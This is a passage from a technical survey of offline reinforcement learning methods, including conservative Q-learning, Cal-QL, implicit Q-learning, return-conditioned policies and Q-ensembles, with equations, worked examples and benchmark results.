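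Newer methods keep the same basic design. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a critic and a cloning penalty and generates actions in one step, but it learns that step by joining shorter ones.

### DOSER and useful unseen actions

All these penalties discourage departures from the data whether they would help or harm. Chen and Chen (2025), in *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a stronger constraint on the backup widens the gap between learned and true values, and they recommend a mild one. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, instead try to penalise only the harmful departures. Their method, DOSER, treats a proposed action as follows:

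1. It adds noise to the action and asks a diffusion model, trained to remove noise from recorded actions, to restore it. A large restoration error marks the action as unseen. The cut-off is a chosen percentile of the errors on the dataset's own actions.
2. For an unseen action, a learned model of the environment predicts the next state. A second diffusion model checks whether that state resembles those in the data.
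3. DOSER compares the predicted state's value with the value of the state that the best familiar action would lead to. It finds that familiar action by sampling ten from the cloned policy.
4. If the predicted state is unfamiliar or has a lower value, DOSER pushes the action's Q-value towards the lowest possible return. Otherwise it pulls the Q-value towards the best familiar action's value plus a bonus for the better next state.

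Suppose the policy proposes 9 units of insulin for a patient with near-normal glucose. DOSER should reject the dose if its model predicts a dangerous fall, but the model's training data contain few such doses. If the model underestimates the fall, the predicted next state could look familiar and safe, and the dose could receive a bonus. DOSER thus relies less on extrapolated Q-values but more on extrapolated model predictions. Wang and colleagues list this dependence on model accuracy as a limitation. The comparison also ignores the immediate reward, so it would miss the penalty for a large dose.

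DOSER averaged 93.2 on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 75.3 for TD3+BC and 93.0 for A2PR, an earlier method that also selects among actions, but only familiar ones. A version of DOSER that penalised every unseen action equally still averaged 91.6. Exempting the apparently useful actions from the penalty raised the average to 92.1, and adding the bonus raised it to 93.2. With four training runs per dataset, this 1.6-point gain is modest evidence that DOSER can distinguish useful unseen actions from harmful ones.

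## Conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, puts a penalty on the critic to reduce its overestimates. A penalty on the policy leaves those overestimates in place and discourages the actor from choosing the overestimated actions. CQL trains the Q-function to give lower values to actions that a policy would be likely to choose and higher values to actions in the data. This makes the actor less likely to choose actions outside the data, so CQL needs neither a separate constraint on the policy nor a model of past behaviour.

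### The loss, term by term

The loss begins with the usual squared error against the Bellman target $y$. CQL adds the average Q-value of actions drawn from a chosen distribution μ, at states from the dataset. Minimising this term lowers values wherever μ puts its weight. CQL also subtracts the average Q-value of the recorded actions, which raises their values. With α as the strength of the penalty, the whole loss is

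$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

In a table, the effect is easy to calculate. If the behaviour policy takes action $a$ in some state with probability $\pi_b(a)$, the part of the loss that involves $Q(a)$ is

$$\alpha\,[\mu(a)-\pi_b(a)]\,Q(a)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi_b(a)\,[Q(a)-y(a)]^2.$$

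Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by $\pi_b(a)$ gives

$$Q(a)=y(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\pi_b(a)}-1\right).$$

An action that μ favours more than the data do ends up below its target, and an action that μ favours less ends up above it. Here is an example with α = 0.5:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour probability $\pi_b$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability under μ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
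| Target $y$ | 1 | 3 |
| New value, lowering term only | 0.94 | −1.5 |
| New value, full loss | 1.44 | −1 |

Action 2 had the higher target but appeared in few records, and after the update action 1 ranks first. The behaviour policy's average value stays at 1.2 because the two penalty terms cancel when averaged under its probabilities. The average under μ falls from 2.8 to −0.76. The new ranking prevents a mistake if action 2's target of 3 was an overestimate, but it puts the better action second if that target was accurate.

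The penalty grows quickly as an action becomes rarer in the data. If action 2 had a behaviour probability of 0.001, its value would fall by about 450. At a probability of exactly zero, the squared-error term disappears and leaves only $\alpha\,\mu(a)\,Q(a)$, a straight line with no minimum, so every gradient step lowers the value further. Kumar and colleagues exclude this case from their proofs by assuming that every action has a nonzero probability in the data. A neural network's shared parameters can slow the fall but do not guarantee a lower limit.

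### The version used in practice

The full algorithm does not fix μ in advance. It chooses the distribution that maximises the average Q-value plus an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many actions. The solution makes μ proportional to $e^{Q}$, and substituting it turns the penalty into

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}[Q(s,a)]\Big].$$

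The first term, *log-sum-exp*, is a smooth version of the maximum. For values of 1 and 3 it equals 3.13, and its gradient puts 12% of the downward pressure on the first action and 88% on the second. These weights are close to the μ in the table, but the pressure on an action now eases as its value falls. With the same data and the targets held fixed, the values would settle at about 1.21 and 1.12, so the action with more data still has the higher value, but by a much smaller margin. The value of an action with no data still falls without limit, though more and more slowly.

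With continuous actions, the algorithm estimates the sum from sampled actions. These estimates are noisy when actions have many dimensions, as with Adroit's robot hand, so Kumar and colleagues also tested a variant that uses the previous policy in choosing μ. It trained more steadily in that setting. Either variant adds about 20 lines of code to soft actor-critic.

### What the theorems guarantee

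Kumar and colleagues proved that, with the lowering term alone, the learned Q-value is, with high probability, no higher than the true one for every action in every recorded state, provided α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error. That error shrinks with the square root of the number of records. With exact backups, any positive α would be enough.

The full loss gives a weaker guarantee. When μ equals the policy π, it bounds the policy's *expected* value, while the values of individual actions can be too high, as 1.44 is in the example if the target of 1 was right. One backup lowers the expected value by

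$$\alpha\sum_a\pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)}-1\right)=\alpha\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a)-\pi_b(a))^2}{\pi_b(a)}.$$

The right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies match. In the example it is 3.56, the fall from 2.8 to −0.76. For a policy very close to the behaviour policy, the right-hand side is nearly zero but the sampling error is not, so the theorem can require an extremely large α.

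The policy also keeps changing during training. The bound then holds if the actor stays close enough to the distribution used in the penalty, which is proportional to $e^Q$. In practice, this means the policy must change slowly, so Kumar and colleagues gave the actor a lower learning rate than the critic.

CQL changes only the critic's loss, but in the tabular setting this amounts to penalising the policy. Kumar and colleagues showed that maximising the conservative value is the same as maximising the return in a model built from the data, minus a multiple of the sum above, which is the *Pearson chi-squared divergence*. This divergence penalises rare actions far more heavily than KL does. A policy that always chooses one action incurs a penalty of 999α if that action's behaviour probability is one in a thousand, and about 1,000,000α if it is one in a million. The KL penalty only doubles between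 these two cases. An overestimate large enough to outweigh a KL penalty may therefore be too small to outweigh this one.

The proofs extend to linear functions and to some neural networks, but not to deep networks as people actually train them.

### Results on mixed data, mazes and small Atari logs

Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with behavior cloning, BEAR and BRAC on D4RL. The CQL scores below are averages over four training runs, and each BRAC score is from whichever of its two versions did better on that dataset.

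| Dataset | Cloning | BEAR | BRAC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 29.0 | 47.6 | 32.3 | 58.0 |
| Walker2d, medium | 6.6 | 33.2 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 111.0 |
| Hopper, random-expert | 10.1 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Walker2d, random-expert | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| AntMaze, medium-play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| AntMaze, large-play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
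| AntMaze, large-diverse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.9 |

CQL performed about as well as the best earlier method on data from a single policy, and much better on datasets that combine random and expert behaviour. Kumar and colleagues point out that BEAR and BRAC depend on a model of past behaviour, which is hard to fit when several policies produced the data. In the large mazes, CQL was the only method that reached the goal, and it succeeded about 15% of the time.

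The Atari test used 1% and 10% of the logs that Agarwal and colleagues had recorded. With 1% of the data, CQL scored 14,012 on Q\*bert, compared with 384 for the best standard method, and 61 on Breakout, compared with 11. It also led on the other three games tested. With 10%, it led on three of the five games, so its advantage was larger with less data.

Kumar and colleagues also checked the lower bound directly. They ran the learned policies in Hopper and subtracted each policy's actual discounted return from the value its critic had predicted:

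| Hopper dataset | CQL | Lowering term only | Lowest of 20 Q-networks | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium-expert | −43 | −151 | 24,050 | 66 |
| medium-replay | −11 | −23 | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| medium | −7 | −157 | 885,000 | 4 |

Only the two forms of CQL gave value estimates below the policy's actual return, and the full loss gave the closer estimates of the two, as expected from the theory. These estimates are averages for one simulated body, so they do not show that the bound holds in every state.

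Another test shows why constraining the actor may not be enough. Kumar and colleagues used expert data from Hopper to compare the value of each recorded action with the highest value among randomly chosen actions. BEAR assigned the best random action a higher value than the recorded one, the difference grew during training, and the policy eventually deteriorated. The recorded action generally had the higher value under CQL, and the policy did not deteriorate.

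### When values sink too far

The main complaint about CQL is that it lowers values more than necessary. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, mixed random and expert data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah and found that CQL's scores fell as the random share rose from 50% to 90%. They argue that a strong penalty holds the policy too close to poor behaviour when most of the data are poor. The test does not isolate that cause, because raising the random share also cut the expert data to a fifth.

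One remedy raises the values of recorded actions further, which cancels the penalty on the policy's expected value until the chi-squared divergence exceeds a chosen tolerance. Within that tolerance, this leaves no margin for sampling error, so the lower bound is no longer guaranteed when the dataset is finite.

Values that are too low do little harm offline if they leave the actions in the right order, but they cause problems when training continues online. Suppose CQL estimates the value of the policy's usual action as 2 when its true value is 10. The policy then tries another action worth 5, and the new data raise that action's estimate to 5. The policy now prefers the worse action until further data correct the estimate for the better one.

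*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in a simulated robot that uses camera images to pick up objects. When online training began, CQL's Q-values jumped and its success rate dropped. The success rate recovered as the Q-values adjusted to the true scale.

Their method keeps the values from sinking below those of a reference policy. They call a Q-function *calibrated* if, in every recorded state, it values the learned policy at least as highly as the reference policy's true value. The behaviour policy is a convenient reference because the returns in the dataset give an estimate of its value, $V_b(s)$, without bootstrapping. Cal-QL changes one line of CQL, replacing $Q(s,a)$ in the lowering term with

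$$\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V_b(s)\big).$$

Once $Q(s,a)$ falls below $V_b(s)$, the maximum no longer depends on it, and the penalty stops pushing it down, whereas CQL's penalty has no such floor. If the clinicians' or demonstrators' value in the example were 6, the penalty would stop lowering the good action's value at about 6, and an action worth 5 would not displace it.

Nakamoto and colleagues tested the methods on 11 tasks, including mazes, a robot kitchen and a robot hand. Every method that had learned offline could keep using the offline data during online training. CQL's average score rose from 42 to 71 during this training, and Cal-QL's rose from 44 to 90. On a pen-turning task, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. When CQL's penalty was dropped at the start of online training, its average fell from 42 to 29.

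How much Cal-QL improves on CQL depends on the data. Nakamoto and colleagues built a narrow maze dataset in which a scripted controller always walked the same route. CQL's values on this dataset were far too low, and its performance dropped during online training and did not recover. Cal-QL's performance did not drop. On a diverse dataset for a maze of the same size, CQL's values were already above the floor that Cal-QL sets almost everywhere, and the two methods did equally well.

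### Targets that follow the recorded actions for longer

Another way to avoid excessive pessimism is to make the targets less dependent on unseen actions, so that a smaller penalty is enough. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep CQL's penalty but replace the one-step target with one that uses several recorded steps:

$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\Big[(1-\lambda)\,Q(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1}))+\lambda\,y_{t+1}\Big].$$

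Setting λ to 0 gives the ordinary Bellman target. A higher λ gives more weight to what happened after the recorded action. If the policy's next action has a mistaken value of 10 and the recorded continuation is worth 2, a target with a λ of 0.7 uses 4.4 instead of 10.

This target is deliberately biased. Without the penalty, the values converge to those of a mixed policy that follows the behaviour policy a fraction λ of the time. Kim and Oh prove that, with a suitable α, the mixture learned with the penalty does at least as well as the behaviour policy. The guarantee does not directly cover the actor, which the algorithm trains as a separate policy. Kim and Oh also note that one-step targets can be better when the data are poor, since longer targets reflect more of the recorded behaviour.

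Over 15 locomotion datasets, conservative Peng's Q(λ) scored 1,252 in total, compared with 1,010 for CQL. On the two large AntMaze datasets it scored 41.6 and 46.6, about three times CQL's scores. It was also less sensitive to α than CQL on Walker2d.

For the online test, Kim and Oh trained offline for 250,000 steps and then online for 300,000, removing the penalty before the online phase but keeping the longer targets. The policy avoided an initial drop in performance or recovered from it quickly. When they switched from CQL to soft actor-critic, a larger α during offline training led to a larger drop. Cal-QL avoided the drop but improved much more slowly.

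### RankQ and data full of failures

Even a calibrated penalty raises every recorded action relative to the alternatives, including actions from failed attempts. Choi and Xu (2026) argue in *RankQ* that this is a serious weakness when most of the data are failures. Their method drops CQL's penalty and adds a loss for each pair of actions that the critic ranks in the wrong order:

$$\log\big(1+e^{\,Q(s,a^-)-Q(s,a^+)}\big),$$

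where $a^+$ is the action that should rank higher. The loss is 0.69 when the values are equal and only 0.007 when $a^+$ leads by 5, so it stops pushing once the order is clear.

For a successful attempt, RankQ ranks the recorded action first, followed by a slightly altered copy, a more heavily altered copy, and a random action. It also ranks the recorded action above an action taken from another state. For a failed attempt, it only ranks the recorded action above a random one. RankQ assumes that actions close to a successful one are usually better than distant ones. This assumption can fail where a small change in the action has a large effect.

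Choi and Xu used RankQ to fine-tune a vision-language-action model, a pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each method trained offline on 200 of the model's own simulated attempts, then online for 800 more. On two of the three tasks, about 80% of the offline attempts failed. RankQ's average success rate was 38.2 percentage points higher than the next best method's. The ranking itself seems to matter, because a version of CQL with the same smooth loss stayed near the starting level on cube stacking, as did one that treated only successful attempts as good examples.

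RankQ's lead was smaller with more data. CQL and Cal-QL also improved on cube stacking, and RankQ finished 13.7 points ahead of Cal-QL in simulation. On a real robot, with 72 trials per policy, the original model succeeded 43.1% of the time, Cal-QL 84.7% and RankQ 88.9%, a lead of three trials over Cal-QL. The 88.9% comes from a checkpoint 40% of the way through RankQ's online training. The fully trained policy matched Cal-QL's 84.7% on the real robot. It had learned to drop the cube from a height, which saved time in the simulator, where cubes barely bounce.

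### ANCHOR and fine-tuning without the old data

In Cal-QL's tests, the learner kept the offline data during online training. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) studied the case where only the pretrained networks are available. They ran CQL with and without the offline data, and its success rate often collapsed early without them. When they removed the conservative penalty during online training, final performance was as good or better on all four tasks tested. A penalty that helps offline can therefore limit later improvement.

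Cho and colleagues also tried penalising changes in the critic. This slowed the critic's changes, but the policy still collapsed. ANCHOR therefore restrains the actor with a KL penalty for departing from the pretrained policy. The penalty's weight falls steadily to zero over the first 40,000 to 160,000 online steps. ANCHOR also allows a small remaining CQL penalty, but setting it to zero worked best on four of the six main tasks.

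These are average success rates over those six tasks, with five training runs each. The early drop is the largest fall from the starting rate within 100,000 online steps.

| Method | Start of online training | Early drop | After 400,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 0.413 | 0.385 | 0.617 |
| Cal-QL | 0.443 | 0.345 | 0.692 |
| ANCHOR | 0.457 | 0.117 | 0.957 |

Cal-QL's early drop is large partly because its success rate fell to zero on both robot kitchen tasks. Its calibration corrects the scale of the values, but this did not protect the policy once the offline data were gone. ANCHOR's results benefit from some tuning, since Cho and colleagues chose its settings separately for each environment.

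Staying near the pretrained policy helps only if that policy already performs well. When the starting success rate was low, the KL penalty made less difference to the early drop. In a larger maze with rare rewards, ANCHOR finished below its starting level, and only Cal-QL improved meaningfully.

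## Learning without evaluating unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning lowers the values of unseen actions, but its critic still has to estimate them. Another option is to keep those actions out of the Bellman targets. A hospital log shows which dose the clinician gave next, so the target can use that recorded action $a'$ in place of the new policy's choice:

$$y = r + \gamma\,Q(s',a').$$

Every Q-value in the loss then belongs to a recorded state-action pair. But the Q-function now describes the behaviour policy, including its mistakes, and the aim is to learn a better policy.

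### One step of improvement

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, found that this drawback often matters little. They estimated the behaviour policy's Q-function and used it to improve the policy only once, whereas most other methods keep alternating between re-estimating the values and changing the policy.

With the same KL penalty and the same amount of tuning, the one-step version scored 55.6, 85.6 and 83.3 on the medium datasets for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, while the alternating version scored 47.4, 75.4 and 54.2. The one-step version was also less sensitive to the strength of the penalty.

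They argue that an estimation error acts like a false reward. If the same data produce similar errors in every round, each new policy moves further towards the state-action pairs with the largest false rewards. To test this, they trained new Q-functions on separate data from the same behaviour policy. The new estimates did not have the upward bias, but their squared error still grew as the policy moved away from the data. Reusing the data therefore seems to cause the overestimation, while distance from the data makes the estimates less accurate.

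One step did worse on random data, scoring 6.9 on HalfCheetah against 16.3 for the alternating version. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021), which also takes a single step, notes that one step is not guaranteed to produce the best policy in general.

Suppose one treatment always leads to an outcome worth 2. Another leads to a state where clinicians choose a follow-up worth 10 in 10% of cases and one worth 0 in the rest. Ignoring discounting, the second treatment is worth 1 under the clinicians' policy, so a single step of policy improvement selects the first. The records contain the follow-up worth 10, but the method needs a second round of evaluation and improvement to select a treatment based on the value of always choosing that follow-up.

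### Expectiles and implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) can find the better plan and still compute every target from recorded actions. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replaced the average over recorded actions with an *expectile*, a kind of lopsided average. The τ-expectile of a set of values is the number $m$ that minimises the average of

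$$L_\tau(x-m)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(x-m)^2 & \text{if } x\ge m,\\ (1-\tau)\,(x-m)^2 & \text{if } x<m.\end{cases}$$

At τ = 0.5, values above and below $m$ count equally, so $m$ is the mean. At τ = 0.9, values above $m$ count nine times as much as values below it, which pulls $m$ upwards.

Take four recorded doses with estimated values of 1, 2, 3 and 10. At the minimum, the weighted distances above and below $m$ balance. For τ = 0.9 this gives

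$$0.9\,(10-m)=0.1\,\big[(m-1)+(m-2)+(m-3)\big],$$

so $m$ = 8.

| τ | Expectile of 1, 2, 3 and 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 |

The expectile never exceeds the largest value, and it approaches that value as τ approaches 1. It also depends on how often each action occurs. When clinicians choose the follow-up worth 10 in 10% of cases, the 0.9-expectile is 5, so IQL would choose the second treatment. If they chose that follow-up in only 1% of cases, the 0.9-expectile would be 0.83, and IQL would make the same mistake as the one-step method. Raising τ to 0.99 would bring the expectile back to 5.

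The algorithm trains two functions in alternation. A state-value network $V$ learns the expectile of the recorded actions' Q-values, and the Q-network bootstraps from $V$:

$$\min_V\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L_\tau\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)\big],\qquad \min_Q\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\big].$$

Kostrikov and colleagues explain why one network is not enough. Suppose a treatment leads to an outcome of 10 or 0 with equal probability. Its correct value is 5, but the 0.9-expectile of its targets is 9, because an expectile gives more weight to high targets whether they come from a good action or a lucky outcome. The ordinary squared error in the second loss averages over outcomes first, so the expectile then reflects only differences between actions.

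After training the values, IQL trains a policy by cloning the recorded actions, giving each a weight that grows exponentially with its *advantage*, $Q(s,a)-V(s)$. This step can wait until the end because training the values doesn't use the policy.

Kostrikov and colleagues proved that $V$ approaches the value of the best policy within the data's support as τ approaches 1. The proof assumes exact expectiles. In practice, a high τ makes training harder. They used τ = 0.9 for AntMaze and 0.7 for locomotion.

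### Errors that remain

No training target in IQL uses the value of an unseen action, so a large error in the estimate for 9 units of insulin cannot spread to earlier states. But the trained policy can still choose an unseen action. Kostrikov and colleagues used a Gaussian policy, which has a single peak and can therefore choose a dose between two groups of recorded ones, as TD3+BC can.

Luck also remains a problem when records are few, as it does for batch-constrained Q-learning, and the expectile favours lucky results. Suppose a state has many recorded actions, all worth 0, whose estimates have independent standard normal errors. The 0.9-expectile is then 0.86 too high. This is milder than the 1.54 for a maximum over just ten actions, but the bias still accumulates through the backups. (IQL offsets some of it by using the lower of two Q-estimates.)

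In continuous problems, almost every state appears in the dataset only once, with one action. IQL can then compare actions only through $V$'s generalisation across similar states, so it still depends on which states the network represents as similar.

IQL's Q-network is no more accurate on unseen actions than other critics. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) used IQL critics to train policies in different ways. On expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, a policy that followed the critic's gradient failed even with a cloning term, while weighted cloning kept a high return at the same nominal setting. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the two methods may move the policy by different amounts at that setting, but it suggests that IQL owes part of its stability to how it trains the policy.

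### Asking for a high return

Return-conditioned policies don't use value estimates. The best known is the Decision Transformer, which Rawat describes as a sequence model trained on logged states, actions and *returns-to-go*, the total reward from each point to the end of the episode. It learns to predict the next action. An operator sets a target return, and the program subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives.

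*RvS* (2021) studies simpler versions, in which the policy receives the current state and either a goal or the average future reward. Rawat reports that a small plain network trained this way matches the Decision Transformer on most D4RL locomotion datasets, so the conditioning seems to matter more than the transformer.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a policy learns from unlimited data. If the operator asks for return $g$, the policy takes action $a$ with probability

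$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\pi_b(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)},$$

where the probabilities of returns are those under the behaviour policy. The formula favours actions that often preceded a return of exactly $g$, whatever else those actions might lead to.

Conditioning a policy on return can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose one action always returns 0.9, and another returns 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise 0. Only the second ever produces a return of 1, so a policy conditioned on 1 always chooses it and averages 0.1. Conditioning on 0.9 would fix this case, but sometimes no target return works. Suppose instead that both actions return either 1 or 0. The better action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while the worse one succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Each accounts for half the successes, so a policy conditioned on 1 chooses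 each half the time and averages 0.5. Averaging the outcomes of each action, as a Q-function does, would identify the better one.

Return conditioning also has trouble with stitching. Suppose the records that start at A pass through B and end in failure, while others start at B and reach the goal at C. No record from A has a return of 1, so the data has no example of how to act at A when the requested return is 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a similar problem with a point moving around a wall. The Decision Transformer failed because it conditions on the whole history, and every history from the starting area continued past the turn to the goal. RvS conditions only on the current state and nearly matched the value-based methods, but it also failed once the data included records that led away from the start in the wrong direction.

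Return conditioning has a theoretical guarantee when the environment is nearly deterministic and the requested return is achievable and present in the data. Even in deterministic problems, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task, because good complete episodes may be extremely rare.

Return conditioning can still do well on good data. On the human demonstrations for Adroit's pen task, the Decision Transformer beat IQL. In Rawat's simulation of a shop pricing perishable stock, RvS earned 97.0% of the best possible return, the Decision Transformer 96.3%, and a variant of IQL 91.8%. Demand was random, but plain cloning earned 96.8%, so the recorded prices were already close to optimal.

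### Results on D4RL

Kostrikov and colleagues compared these approaches on the same versions of the datasets. The table gives total normalised scores.

| Method | Locomotion (9 datasets) | AntMaze (6 datasets) | Two largest mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 466.7 | 100.2 | 0.0 |
| Cloning the best 10% of episodes | 666.2 | 134.2 | 6.0 |
| Decision Transformer | 672.6 | 112.2 | 0.0 |
| One-step improvement | 684.6 | 125.3 | 0.0 |
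| TD3+BC | 677.4 | 163.8 | 0.2 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 698.5 | 303.6 | 30.7 |
| IQL | 692.4 | 378.0 | 87.1 |

On locomotion, every method except plain cloning scores within about 5% of the best. Cloning only the best tenth of the episodes works nearly as well because many locomotion datasets contain good complete runs. The datasets for the larger mazes contain few or none, and methods that evaluate only the behaviour policy, or no policy, score close to zero on them. Raising τ also improved IQL's AntMaze scores, as expected if its advantage comes from joining records. On one of the small mazes, however, IQL scored 62.2, well below conservative Q-learning's 84.0.

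Rawat quotes the Decision Transformer's original locomotion result, an average of 74.7 against 54.2 for conservative Q-learning. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that such comparisons took conservative Q-learning's results from earlier versions of the datasets, which generally give lower scores. On matching versions, conservative Q-learning averages 77.6, slightly above the Decision Transformer's 74.7.

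A small maze shows more directly what one-step policy improvement misses. The dataset contained one optimal route and 99 random ones, and a quarter of all moves took the agent to a random location. Under the mostly random behaviour policy, state values fell quickly with distance from the goal, and the one-step policy performed poorly. IQL with a τ of 0.95 learned values close to the true optimal ones.

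IQL also trained about four times as fast as conservative Q-learning in the same software. Researchers still often build on it. For example, in *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience*, Bagatella, Albaba and colleagues (2026) improved policies trained with a goal-seeking version of IQL by briefly retraining them on relevant records during each attempt.

### Sixteen robots and a distribution of values

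*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a method related to IQL to train one vision-language-action model for 16 two-armed robots. The eight tasks included restocking shelves, making cocktails and brewing tea, and some took three to five minutes. Training began offline with 652.5 hours of data, about a third of it from failures. Together, the robots then collected roughly 60 more hours, with people stepping in when needed.

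As in IQL, the Q-network bootstraps from an optimistic summary of the recorded actions' values. But in this method $V$ learns the whole distribution of those values, divided into 201 bins, and the target uses a *quantile* of it. A quantile depends on how many values lie below it, not on how far below it they are. For the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, the 0.5-quantile is 2 and the 0.9-quantile is 10. The method also uses the spread of the distribution as a measure of uncertainty, and lowers the quantile level τ in states where the spread is wide.

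The scores below are averages over the eight tasks. They combine success rates on the restocking tasks with human ratings of each stage of the longer tasks.

| Training | Offline only | After online training |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.76 | – |
| Expectile regression | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Distribution with adaptive τ | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The difference was largest on the long tasks after online training, where the distributional method scored 0.91 and expectile regression 0.78. Wang and colleagues argue that the distributional method does better because a distribution preserves rare successes that a single number blurs. In their offline test, however, it scored 0.84, the same as expectile regression, when τ was fixed at 0.52, the average from the adaptive run. The offline gain may therefore come mainly from adjusting τ to the uncertainty rather than from learning a distribution.

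An average τ of 0.52 is also barely above the median, so the offline stage used little of the optimism that IQL relies on in mazes. Wang and colleagues raised the starting value of τ from 0.6 to 0.9 for the online stage, where new data can correct mistakes.

Their policy training also differs from IQL. Weighted cloning needs the probability of each recorded action, which is hard to compute for a model that generates movements through many small steps. They instead used the critic's gradient at actions generated by a cloned policy, with a KL penalty for moving away from that policy. The value targets still use only recorded actions, but the policy update again depends on the critic's estimates for actions that may not be in the data.

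## Using disagreement between value networks as a warning

Unlike a single Q-network, an *ensemble* of Q-networks can indicate which value estimates are poorly supported by the data. The networks in an ensemble are trained separately on the same records, starting from different random weights. Training brings their estimates closer together at recorded actions, where each network is trained to match a target, but not at unseen ones. The spread of the estimates can therefore serve as a measure of *epistemic uncertainty*, which is uncertainty caused by a lack of data.

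Pessimistic methods use a deliberately low summary of the estimates, either their minimum or their mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation. The second is called a *lower confidence bound*. Suppose five networks score two doses of insulin for the same patient:

| Dose | Five estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units, often given | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 1.94 | 1.9 |
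| 9 units, never given | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4.0, 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.63 | 1.07 | 0.5 |

The 9-unit dose looks better by the mean. Both low summaries reverse the choice, and so does subtracting more than about 0.45 standard deviations from the mean. An unseen dose keeps its value if the networks agree on it, as they might for a dose between two common ones. Conservative Q-learning doesn't check for agreement, so it can lower the value of an unseen action even when the networks could estimate it well.

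### How many networks the minimum needs

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, tested the minimum with no other safeguard. BCQ had mixed the scores of two networks, but it also restricted the actions. An and colleagues took soft actor-critic and changed only the number of Q-networks, $N$. In their method, SAC-N, every network trains towards

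$$y=r+\gamma\min_{j=1,\dots,N}Q_j(s',a'),$$

apart from soft actor-critic's usual bonus for random behaviour, and the actor maximises the same minimum.

If the estimates for an action are normally distributed, their minimum is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean for two networks, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.04 for 500. Taking the minimum biases the estimate downward, just as taking the maximum biases it upward in the optimizer's curse. Adding networks makes the estimate more pessimistic, but going from 10 to 500 only roughly doubles the penalty.

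SAC-N averaged 84.5 over 18 locomotion datasets, compared with 73.7 for conservative Q-learning and 16.2 for ordinary soft actor-critic with two networks. Many networks alone are not enough, since REM, which never takes the minimum, averaged 6.2 even though An and colleagues tried up to 1,000 networks.

The number of networks they used varied widely. EDAC, in the last column, is their improved method.

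| Datasets | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, all six | 10 | 10 |
| Walker2d, expert | 100 | 10 |
| Walker2d, other five | 20 | 10 |
| Hopper: random, medium, expert | 500 | 50 |
| Hopper, other three | 200 | 50 |
| Adroit, pen (two datasets) | 100 | 20 |
| Adroit, other six | 100 | 50 |

Some of these numbers are higher than necessary, because An and colleagues tried to keep the settings similar for each body. Five networks or fewer were enough on the medium-replay data and the equivalent data from the expert's training. Training 500 networks took about twice as long as training two and used four times the memory. The networks were small and ran in parallel, so large models would need much more compute.

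### Making the slopes differ

SAC-N needed so many networks on Hopper partly because the networks extrapolated in similar ways. Suppose they all agree on the value of a recorded action $a$, and the policy moves a distance $k$ away from it in direction $w$. Each estimate changes by about $k$ times that network's slope in that direction, so

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[Q_j(s,a+kw)\big]\approx k^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big[w\cdot\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big].$$

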